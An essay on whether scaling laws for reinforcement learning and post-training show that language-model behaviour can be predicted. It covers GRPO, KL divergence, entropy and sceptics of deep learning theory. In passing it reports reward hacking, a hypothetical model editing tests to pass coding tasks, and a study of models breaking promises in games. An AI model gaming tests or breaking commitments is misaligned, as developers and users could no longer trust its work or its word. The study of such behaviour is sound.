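# Scaling laws for reinforcement learning and post-training as evidence against sceptics of deep learning theory

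## Reinforcement learning after pretraining, and what it means to predict a model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a model has learned to predict text. Researchers have found that performance in this later phase often follows simple curves. These curves look like evidence against sceptics of deep learning theory, the field that tries to explain why neural networks learn what they learn. The sceptics doubt that the field will produce a theory able to predict models' behaviour in time for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They also think reinforcement learning makes such a theory harder to produce.

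### From text predictor to assistant

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the calendar for 2009.

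Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token, much as in pretraining. This teaches the model the format of question and reply.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The weakness of this method is that it optimises for scores that only approximate what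 people want.

Some tasks need no such stand-in, because a program can check the answer by comparing a number with the known solution of a maths problem or by running code against tests. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the response earns a reward of 1 if the function passes every test and 0 otherwise. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that models learn form from examples, taste from preferences and judgment from checkable tasks.

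Real training runs combine these ingredients in many ways. A run's recipe is its full set of choices, such as algorithm, loss, data, batch size and numerical precision, and Lambert's history of recipes shows that they have grown more elaborate. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) followed the three classic steps, with training on roughly 10,000 examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 checkable problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on examples, then by reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 fresh examples, then by reinforcement learning again. Several developers now train ten or so specialist models and teach a single student model from all of them. Developers have not settled on an order for the stages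 either. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four consecutive stages of reinforcement learning, most of it on checkable problems, with human preferences left to a short final phase.

Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of training compute. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. That ratio is already out of date. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two successive OpenAI reasoning models.

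### One training step with four answers

A model can be treated as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(*y*|*x*) to each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses this notation to compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning maximizes the sum of log π(*y*|*x*) over a fixed collection of prompts and supplied answers. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward *R*(*x*,*y*) over answers that the policy itself produces, with only the reward coming from outside the model.

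The most common algorithm for checkable tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77, and the model samples four answers: 77, 75, 58 and 79. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than its siblings:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

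The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. For each answer, the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction to change the parameters to make that answer more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the answer's advantage, averages the four results and moves the parameters a step in that direction. A positive advantage raises an answer's probability and a negative one lowers it.

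A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the size of this update. Its chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−θ), which starts at 25%. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Weighted by the advantages and averaged over the four samples, these gradients give an update of 0.433. With a step size of 1, θ rises from −1.10 to −0.67 and the chance of a right answer rises from 25% to 34%. Real step sizes are far smaller, and real algorithms also clip the update to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

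PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the policy's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training makes a correct line of arithmetic in a wrong answer less likely along with the mistake.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert reports that many teams therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of magnifying rare results. A single right answer in sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each of eight right answers in sixteen. A variant of the algorithm omits the division.

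### How far a policy has moved, and how much it still varies

Researchers follow a policy through thousands of such steps with two measures in particular. The first, KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the policy it started from. For each response, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

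KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(*y*) · ln[new(*y*)/old(*y*)]

Suppose there are only two possible responses, and training takes the policy from 50/50 to 90/10. Then the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If training leaves the policy unchanged, the divergence is 0. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51 instead, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

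Developers can also use KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting policy, by subtracting a multiple of the divergence from the reward. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, where a model collects reward in ways its developers did not intend. The same paper notes that some recent work drops the penalty. Lambert connects the change to longer runs and to checkable rewards, which are harder to exploit than a reward model. Even without the penalty, anyone with both the starting and trained models can measure the KL divergence between them.

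Policy entropy, the second measure, is about how spread out the probabilities are at a given moment:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*y*) · ln *p*(*y*)

The 50/50 policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the 90/10 policy 0.33. For a language model, researchers usually compute entropy over the possible next tokens and average it over positions in the text. Entropy and KL divergence measure different things. A policy that flips from 90/10 to 10/90 has the same entropy as before, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.76 nats.

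Entropy matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries. Suppose, as before, that samples come in groups of four, and that there are two possible answers, one of them right. If the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, all four samples agree one time in eight. At 90/10 they agree about two times in three, and at 99/1, 96% of the time. Whenever they agree, there is nothing to compare, so the step is wasted. A policy with low entropy explores little, so if it settles early on a mediocre answer, it has few chances to find a better one.

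### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters or the amount of data or computing power used to train it. The standard example comes from pretraining, where the formula predicts the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats means that the model assigned the correct token a probability of about 13.5%, on a geometric average.

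Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to this loss in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the picture in 2022 with a formula of this shape:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became, since text is never fully predictable. The exponents α and β are both near 0.3, so ten times the parameters roughly halves the second term and ten times the data roughly halves the third. This is a fitted law, meaning that researchers chose the shape of the formula and estimated its constants from data rather than deriving them from first principles.

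The formula counts as a success partly because it is short yet describes models that differ in size by orders of magnitude. More important, developers could use it to decide how to divide their training compute between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. They then trained Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, which outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher for about the same training compute. That result is some reason to trust the formula.

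A scaling law can predict a model's performance without explaining it. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a scaling law may summarize behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. A researcher can use an exponent of 0.3 for years without knowing where it comes from. That gap hardly matters for choosing the size of the next model, so long as the next model resembles the previous ones. It matters more when conditions change, because without a mechanism it is hard to say in advance which changes will break the law.

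The pretraining formula does not simply carry over to reinforcement learning, partly because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues got steadier fits from an S-shaped curve, which flattens towards an asymptote, the level it approaches as compute grows without limit.

### Three things called prediction

Papers on scaling use "predict" for achievements that differ greatly in difficulty, and much of the disagreement over these laws depends on which achievement the word refers to.

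The easiest task is fitting a curve to existing data. A formula with three or four adjustable constants can pass close to many smooth sets of points, so a good fit shows little more than that the curve's shape is compatible with the data. Two different formulas may fit equally well and diverge just beyond the last point.

Extending a curve to later data is a stricter test than fitting it to data already collected. In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, extended it to 100,000, and found that the later measurements lay close to the extension. The constants had no chance to adapt to those measurements, so this is real evidence. But researchers still choose which formula to use and which early points to leave out, and they may choose after seeing how runs of this kind tend to go. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, start most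 of their fits at around 1,500 GPU-hours because the results are more stable that way. Pretraining researchers do the same, and the choice is sensible, but it is informed by experience with the curves.

An advance prediction removes that freedom, because the forecaster fixes it before anyone has seen the data that will test it. OpenAI made such a prediction for GPT-4's pretraining loss. According to its 2023 technical report, it made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The final loss closely matched the forecast. This success carries weight because the forecast could have failed, and OpenAI could not have adjusted a constant afterwards to make it fit.

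### Scores and dispositions

Pretraining loss, average reward and pass rate are all scores, meaning measures of average performance on a fixed set of tasks. To measure a coding pass rate, researchers might sample a model's answers to a thousand programming problems, run the tests and report the fraction that pass. Anyone who repeats this with the same problems, tests and sampling settings should get nearly the same number, so scores are well suited to curve fitting.

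A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations, including ones it was neither trained nor tested on. One example is the tendency to break a promise when breaking it would earn reward. Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied this tendency in nine language models using six classic games (*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, 2026). In each game, the players publicly announce a move, then choose their real moves in private. In one of the games, Public Goods, every player gets five tokens and can put some into a common pool, which grows by half and is split equally. With three players, each token in the pool returns only half a token to its giver. A player who promises all five tokens but secretly gives none therefore ends up 2.5 tokens richer than if they had kept the promise, and each of the others ends up 2.5 tokens poorer. Averaged over all the games, the models broke their promises in 56.6%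 of scenarios.

That 56.6% is another score, an average over a fixed set of games, and the details of the study show how shaky it can be to infer a disposition from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, models from Anthropic and Alibaba, both had that overall rate. In the three-player version of Public Goods, though, Claude broke its promise 42% of the time and Qwen 83%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone must bear a cost or everybody suffers a larger one, Claude broke its promise 50% of the time and Qwen never did. The experimenters also assigned the promises themselves and told each model in the prompt to maximize its payout, so a model that breaks its word may be doing little more than following instructions. We would like to know whether it would go back on a commitment it had made to a customer on its own, with no such instruction.

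A coding pass rate is even further from that question. Reinforcement learning on code rewards passing tests, and the reward has no term for keeping promises. But the training changes the same parameters that determine how the model acts on its promises, so it could affect that behaviour in ways nobody intended. The pass rate could rise smoothly, and even predictably, while the model became more reliable about its commitments, became less reliable, or stayed the same. Sceptics can accept every scaling curve and still say that the behaviour people worry about remains unpredicted. Their opponents can reply that a science of behaviour would be expected to start with scores that follow laws. The two sides still have to settle how much anyone can infer about a model's dispositions from regularities in its scores.

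## The sceptical case against a timely theory

Most people who work on AI expect little from deep learning theory. In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), the LessWrong writer LawrenceC finds this pessimism among the engineers who build the models, academics who used to do theory, and most of the independent AI safety community. The post is one of several in which LawrenceC explains what the field has failed to deliver. Sceptics argue that classical theory could not explain why large networks work on new data, and that the theories that replaced it aim lower and have produced few useful predictions. They add that post-training brings its own difficulties, and that there may be little time left to deal with them.

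### How classical learning theory failed

A network generalizes if it does well on examples it did not see in training. From the mid-1980s, theorists tried to guarantee this in advance with bounds of roughly the following form (leaving out constants and logarithms):

test error ≤ training error + √(complexity / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and complexity measures how many patterns a type of model could fit. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that models of that type can fit under every possible labelling. With a complexity of 500 and 50,000 examples, the last term is 0.1, so test error can exceed training error by at most 10 percentage points. With a complexity of a million, the term is about 4.5, and the bound rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

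LawrenceC recalls in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) that, by the usual measures of complexity, even a network with 100,000 parameters should have been useless on new data, yet networks with tens of millions were beating every other method at recognizing images. Theorists hoped that networks trained in the normal way were simpler than their size suggested, and searched for a measure that would show this.

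Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, undermined that hope by training image classifiers on a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with the labels assigned at random. The networks memorized the labels almost perfectly. According to LawrenceC's account, this took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true labels. On new pictures, a network trained this way is right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

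The same architecture and training algorithm produce a network that generalizes when the labels are true and one that does not when they are random. A complexity measure that depends only on the architecture and the algorithm has the same value for both networks, so it cannot explain why only one generalizes. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) ask what training performance lets us deduce about performance on new data, and write that Zhang and colleagues showed the answer could be "nothing at all."

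A commenter under LawrenceC's post objected that a 2014 textbook already offered a way around this. Theorists can divide a type of model into many smaller classes, some simple and some complicated, and give each class its own bound. A network that falls in a simple class then gets a useful guarantee, even though other networks of the same type can memorize noise. On this view, Zhang and colleagues showed only that nobody had found the right measure of simplicity.

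Theorists spent the next few years looking for one. LawrenceC's follow-up post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), describes how Nagarajan and Kolter tested the leading candidates in 2019. They trained small networks on larger and larger sets of handwritten digits. Test error fell as the data grew, but the candidates' bounds rose. Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a simple case in which they proved that no bound of this general family can work. These results don't rule out a cleverer kind of explanation, and LawrenceC reads them partly as a list of conditions that such an explanation would have to meet, though none has met them yet.

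### Lower ambitions and few predictions

Much of the field has since changed its goal. "There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning" (Simon et al., 2026) describes a successor called learning mechanics, which studies training through coarse averages and tries to predict average behaviour. In a review of the paper, LawrenceC accepts that there will be some theory of this kind but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. LawrenceC argues that theorists have so far mostly used it to explain regularities that experimenters had already found.

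LawrenceC allows one notable exception, a method called muP. It gives rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as a network gets wider, so that developers can tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. LawrenceC credits it only grudgingly, arguing that people could have found the rules by experiment or with a toy model. That seems a little harsh, since having the rules still saves people the trial and error.

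Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on such theory, defended it in the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* by comparing it to physics before the Second World War. In his analogy, physicists want to know whether the sun will destroy the earth. They have some rough heuristics, a good account of the hydrogen atom and a few limiting cases, none of which comes close to explaining the sun. A critic would be mistaken to conclude that they are on the wrong track, because physicists built the eventual theory out of pieces like these.

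LawrenceC replied that those physicists already knew a great deal about the sun. They had worked out its composition from its light, and they had charts relating the brightness of stars to their temperature. They also knew that a helium nucleus weighs about 0.7% less than the four hydrogen nuclei that form it, which pointed to the source of the sun's energy. Deep learning theory has scaling laws, which are something like the charts, but only the most rudimentary counterpart to the knowledge of the sun's composition or energy source. LawrenceC's own comparison is with Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, although biological evidence required hundreds of millions. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or relativity, and more work in classical mechanics would not have helped.

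The analogy may favour scaling laws more than LawrenceC intended. Astronomers drew their charts in the early 1900s and, although it took decades, understood much of what lay behind them by the 1930s. A regularity without a known mechanism can therefore be a decent place to start.

Sceptics also disagree about what to do. Many have given up on theory altogether. LawrenceC wants "much more theory research" but objects to both the classical approach and the modesty of its replacement. After the exchange with Vaintrob and some further reading, LawrenceC became slightly more optimistic about Vaintrob's work, which borrows mean-field methods from physics.

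A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues instead that the missing piece is a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to derive this from the tasks' loss functions alone. LawrenceC answers that the learning process must matter too, since a rock does not generalize however much data it gets. LawrenceC also asks why we should assume that an adequate explanation exists at all.

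### Why post-training makes prediction harder

The Ruby example is already a problem for predicting the effects of post-training. Developers train a model on one set of tasks and want to know how its behaviour will change on others, which is hard to predict without a measure of similarity between tasks. A sceptic can raise several more difficulties that do not arise for LawrenceC's main examples, image classifiers trained once on a fixed set of pictures.

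One is that in reinforcement learning each update changes the answers the model will train on next, so small accidents can grow. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task in one answer out of a thousand, by editing the tests, and the cheat earns full reward. In a run of 1,600 sampled answers, there is a 20% chance that the cheat never appears and so is never reinforced. In the other 80% of runs, training reinforces the cheat, which then appears more often and is reinforced further. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore end with different habits. In a larger run of 100,000 samples, this cheat is practically certain to appear, but rarer behaviour still depends on luck. A cheat with a probability of one in 100,000 would have a 37% chance of never appearing.

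Training in stages is another difficulty, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. To forecast the end of a run with four stages, like ZAYA1-8B's, a theorist would need a law for each stage and an account of how earlier stages change the constants in later laws. For example, if an early stage lowers policy entropy, a later one has less variety to select from. Four stages can come in 24 orders, and no developer will try them all. Engineers do forecast other long processes successfully, usually by taking measurements between steps, but nobody knows which measurements would be enough for a language model.

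Recipes also change from one generation of models to the next, and the changes are speeding up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that algorithmic improvements at Anthropic now accumulate two to three times as fast as they used to. At that rate, improvements that used to take a year take four to six months. A team that spends six months fitting and checking a law may finish after developers have replaced the recipe it describes. How much this matters depends on whether the law still holds for the new recipe, which researchers can test.

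The last difficulty is that the laws describe aggregate measures such as pass rates, which rare behaviour barely changes. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks would miss it about nine times out of ten, and the behaviour would change a pass rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. Over a million tasks it would still happen about 100 times.

In an example from Nagarajan and Kolter's paper, a network's average error fell steadily while it failed completely on certain points. As LawrenceC describes it, they trained the network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1, both in 1,000 dimensions. The network did well on new random points, and improved as the training set grew. Then they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere. The network got every moved point wrong, because it had learned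 to give the same answer everywhere near a training point, and more training data did not help. The example is artificial, and is only weak evidence of how common such failures are in language models.

### How much time there may be

These difficulties would be less worrying if theorists had decades to work on them, but a study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives reason to doubt that they do. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

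The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They roughly mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was their biggest single source, so the forecast is not independent evidence.

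Other forecasters expect artificial general intelligence much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites an expert panel, LEAP, whose median date was 2050. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. Today's theory has to be nearly ready now if Lifland and colleagues are right, but if LEAP is right, it has more than 20 years to mature and this part of the sceptical case is much weaker.

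Faster research could also help theorists. Simon and colleagues make this point in their paper and expect a period in which people do theory with AI assistance. LawrenceC thinks this is the weakest of their replies, largely because of doubts that the present work is useful. METR's evidence does not settle whether AI will speed up theory, because much of it concerns tasks with clear answers. Proving a theorem is such a task, but deciding what a useful theory of model behaviour should measure has no clear answer, and AI may speed it up less.

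### What should change a sceptic's mind

A reader of *The paper that killed deep learning theory* asked what Zhang and colleagues would have found if the classical measures had been right. LawrenceC answered that the networks would have failed to fit random labels, or would have needed far more training to do it, perhaps 100 times as many steps. They actually needed at most 3.5 times as many. This answer is a good model for a standard of evidence because it makes clear which results would have supported the theory and which would have counted against it. LawrenceC's standard for new theories is vaguer, since it requires them to offer a clear new insight, as relativity and quantum mechanics did, or to produce interesting empirical results, and people can disagree indefinitely about what is interesting.

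For post-training, a stricter version could use advance predictions of behaviour. Suppose a developer is about to add a stage of reinforcement learning on code to a model that breaks its promises 50% of the time in games like those of Shi and colleagues. Before the stage starts, researchers publish a forecast that the rate will end up between 60% and 65%, and fix the games, prompts and sampling settings. The developer trains the model and somebody else measures the result. A sceptic should take notice if such forecasts meet four conditions:

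- The recipe differs from every recipe used to fit the forecasting method, in a way that the researchers specify beforehand.
- The forecasts are more accurate than two cheap guesses, that nothing will change and that the change will equal the average of earlier runs.
- Over 20 or more runs, ranges that the researchers give with 90% confidence contain the result about 90% of the time.
- Some of the forecasts concern rare behaviour, with enough samples to check them. To conclude with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks without a single case.

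The forecasts could come from a fitted law or from first principles. The source should not matter to someone who doubts that theory can predict anything useful, though it will matter to someone who wants an explanation. Running the same test on pass rates would be much easier, but success would refute only the broadest sceptical claim, that nobody can predict post-training at all.

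## The case that simple laws already predict post-training

Optimists can accept most of what sceptics say about the history of deep learning theory, because their own case rests on newer evidence. Researchers who looked for simple formulas to describe post-training found several, and some of these matched later stretches of training that were not used to fit them. Optimists think a theory could develop from such formulas, much as astronomers charted the stars before physicists explained them.

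### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest defence of theory in general. It is the learning mechanics paper that LawrenceC reviewed. Its 14 authors point out that anyone who runs training can write down the network, data, objective and update rule, and can record every parameter at every step. The obstacle to a theory is complexity, and they describe five bodies of work that reduce it.

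One consists of toy models that theorists can solve exactly. Take a "network" that multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, and train it to multiply by a target *s*, with half the squared error as the loss. If the weights start equal and the steps are tiny, the product *u* = *ab* obeys

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that levels off at *s*. Starting from 0.001, the product reaches half of a target of 3 at time 1.3, but doesn't reach half of a target of 1 until time 3.5. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that deep linear networks, which chain many such multiplications, can split a task into separate patterns that each follow an equation of this type. The networks therefore learn the strongest patterns first. Realistic networks similarly tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

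Other theorists take some quantity, such as a network's width, to infinity. In *Learning mechanics*, an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds this research, Simon compares the method to the physics of gases. Tracking 100 particles in a box is hard, but with 10^20 of them a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature. Very wide networks also become simpler, in a way that depends on how theorists scale the final layer. If they divide its weights by the square root of the width, the network can fit its data while its internal representations barely change. The representations adapt to the data, as they do in practice, if theorists divide by the width itself.

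A third approach starts from regularities in experiments. Scaling laws are the best-known example, but another shows more clearly how an explanation can follow. On a parabola with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1 and each step lands farther away. The boundary is a curvature of 2/η, which here is 20. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when every step uses the whole dataset, the sharpest curvature of a real network's loss typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists later explained why training stays near the boundary without diverging, but they still can't fully explain the climb.

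The fourth body of work concerns settings such as learning rate and batch size, and includes muP, which LawrenceC counts as an exception. The fifth covers behaviour that very different networks share. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If this behaviour depends so little on the details of a network, it may have a simple explanation.

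Simon and colleagues mostly study aggregates, such as a loss averaged over many examples, and want theories to make numerical predictions that experiments could contradict. They acknowledge that nobody can use current theory to reliably calculate a scaling law's exponent from the data and architecture before measuring it. They also acknowledge that most large-scale statistics follow no simple law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

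LawrenceC complained in *Quick Paper Review* that all this is too modest. In the interview released with the paper, Simon had already accepted that deep learning will not have an end-to-end theory for a while. But he argued that organized "pockets" of understanding are useful to the people who work in them, and he hopes these will join up within the next decade or so. The paper adds that a map with all the detail of the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

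This answers the charge of modesty well, since nobody faults the gas laws for ignoring individual molecules. It will not reassure someone worried about what a particular model will do. Simon and colleagues themselves class a model's capabilities, personality and goals as its psychology, which they call the level farthest from their own work. A decade would also be too long if Lifland and colleagues are right about timelines.

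Very little of the paper's evidence comes from post-training. Most of it concerns linear networks, small or very wide networks, image classifiers and pretraining loss. The only remark about fine-tuning is that it may change a language model so little that linear equations describe the process well. Reinforcement learning appears only in a list of open questions, one of which is whether solvable models could be applied to it. The programme gives optimists a precedent, but they need other work to show that it extends to reinforcement learning.

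### Ratings that rise in a straight line

Some of the newest support comes from agents that play computer games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival and exploration game. They fitted a law for performance to runs with training budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 arithmetic operations, then tested it at 10^18 and 10^19.

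The agents play alone, so the researchers invented contests between them. Two agents play the same set of game levels separately, and whichever collects more reward on a level wins it. The win rates determine an Elo rating, the measure used for chess players. In Craftax, the best rating at a compute budget *C* followed

Elo = 223.86 · log₁₀ *C* − 1987

Each tenfold increase in compute should therefore add about 224 points, which corresponds to beating the previous agent 78% of the time.

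The forecasts for the two games were wrong by about 6 percentage points of win rate at ten times the largest budget used for the fit, and by about 11 at 100 times. In Craftax the formula predicted a rating of 2,267 and the agents reached 2,186, so an agent with the predicted rating would have beaten the real ones 61% of the time instead of 50%. That is a respectable forecast so far beyond the fitted budgets, but it makes the law look somewhat more accurate than it was. With the settings calculated from the researchers' laws, the final tenfold increase in compute added only 123 points in Craftax, a little over half of the predicted gain. In Starpilot it added 210 points of a predicted 241.

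The laws still helped Zheng and colleagues choose the model size, batch size and learning rate for their largest Craftax run, which scored 54.0% on the benchmark. The previous best published result was 20.6%, but that agent trained on 4 billion frames of the game, while theirs trained on 135 billion.

Average reward was much harder to predict than Elo. A straight-line law for it extrapolated worse in Starpilot, and in Craftax it did not fit even the earlier data well. Zheng and colleagues explain that the size of a game's rewards need not track an agent's progress smoothly. This is a good example of a law that appears only when researchers measure the right quantity. Elo was not an arbitrary choice, because earlier researchers had already found that it scales predictably for agents that play board games. This matters because a sceptic might suspect that researchers can always find some quantity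 that gives a straight line.

### Predict, intervene, design

Forecasting a rating is only a first step towards controlling what training produces. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, describe three abilities that would show progress towards a science of AI, each harder than the one before:

1. **Predict.** Researchers forecast a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins. For instance, partly trained versions of a large model give a better forecast of which texts it will memorize than smaller, fully trained models do.
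2. **Intervene.** Developers notice that a run is heading somewhere bad and redirect it. If a model is starting to memorize sensitive text, they could change the data before the habit sets in.
3. **Design.** Developers choose the properties they want and construct training that reliably produces them. Nobody can yet train an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they hold that job in US labour statistics. Using the same proportions in the training images isn't enough.

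The title refers to film crews who leave mistakes for editors to correct. Similarly, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company quietly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues see much of post-training as this kind of patch for behaviour that developers do not understand.

*Position* is fairly strict about how far scaling laws have come. Its conference abstract says that these laws "have reached the first level for loss", and that the challenge is to extend all three levels to capabilities, biases and safety, though the full paper mentions recent successes in predicting some benchmarks. The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted to pass rates also look like a start on predicting capabilities, at least for a fixed recipe.

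Biderman and colleagues warn that complete success at all three levels would not amount to understanding. Someone could forecast a property by fitting past runs, or find a good recipe by trying enough of them, without knowing why the forecast or the recipe works.

### From regularities to optimism

The optimists' inference can be set out in four premises:

1. Sceptics expected post-training to be too messy for simple laws.
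2. Researchers have found simple laws in post-training.
3. Simple laws can appear in a messy process only if its small-scale mess averages out.
4. If the mess averages out for scores, it will also average out for the other things we want to predict.

If all four are true, the mess of post-training is no great obstacle to a predictive theory. Different sceptics reject different premises.

LawrenceC accepted that aggregate statistics show clear regularities, complaining only that theorists do little with them, and so would object to premise 1. But the premise isn't a straw man, since Khatri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for scaling reinforcement learning remained "more art than science", with nothing comparable to the predictive methods of pretraining.

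Someone with strict standards for forecasting would reject premise 2, arguing that a fitted curve does not yet count as a law. Optimists can respond with Khatri and colleagues' extension from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and with formulas for reward-model overoptimization, policy entropy and test-time compute. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses one family of formulas to extrapolate both Starpilot training and a model's error rate on a maths test as the model reasons for longer. But the data for both came from earlier papers, so neither result was predicted in advance.

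Premise 3 has good support from physics. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that microscopic details can stop mattering at larger scales, which is why magnets and water behave alike near certain critical points. Biderman and colleagues also cite thermodynamics and genetics as successful sciences of random processes.

But averaging works best when the accidents are independent. Khatri and colleagues measure a pass rate on 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, enough that sampling noise typically moves the result by less than half a percentage point. However, all those answers come from the same parameters, so if an accident early in training made the model worse at everything, the researchers would have to repeat the run to average it away. Zheng and colleagues ran each configuration in their main experiments ten times, while Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hour result comes from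 a single run.

A sceptic who worries about changing recipes can also accept that the messy details average out within one recipe but deny that this helps predict the results of the next. Khatri and colleagues found that different recipes level off at different pass rates, so some details evidently do not average out.

Premise 4 is the weakest, and people who worry about models' dispositions have the most reason to reject it. A pass rate is an average, and the details it discards may affect whether a model keeps its promises in an unfamiliar situation.

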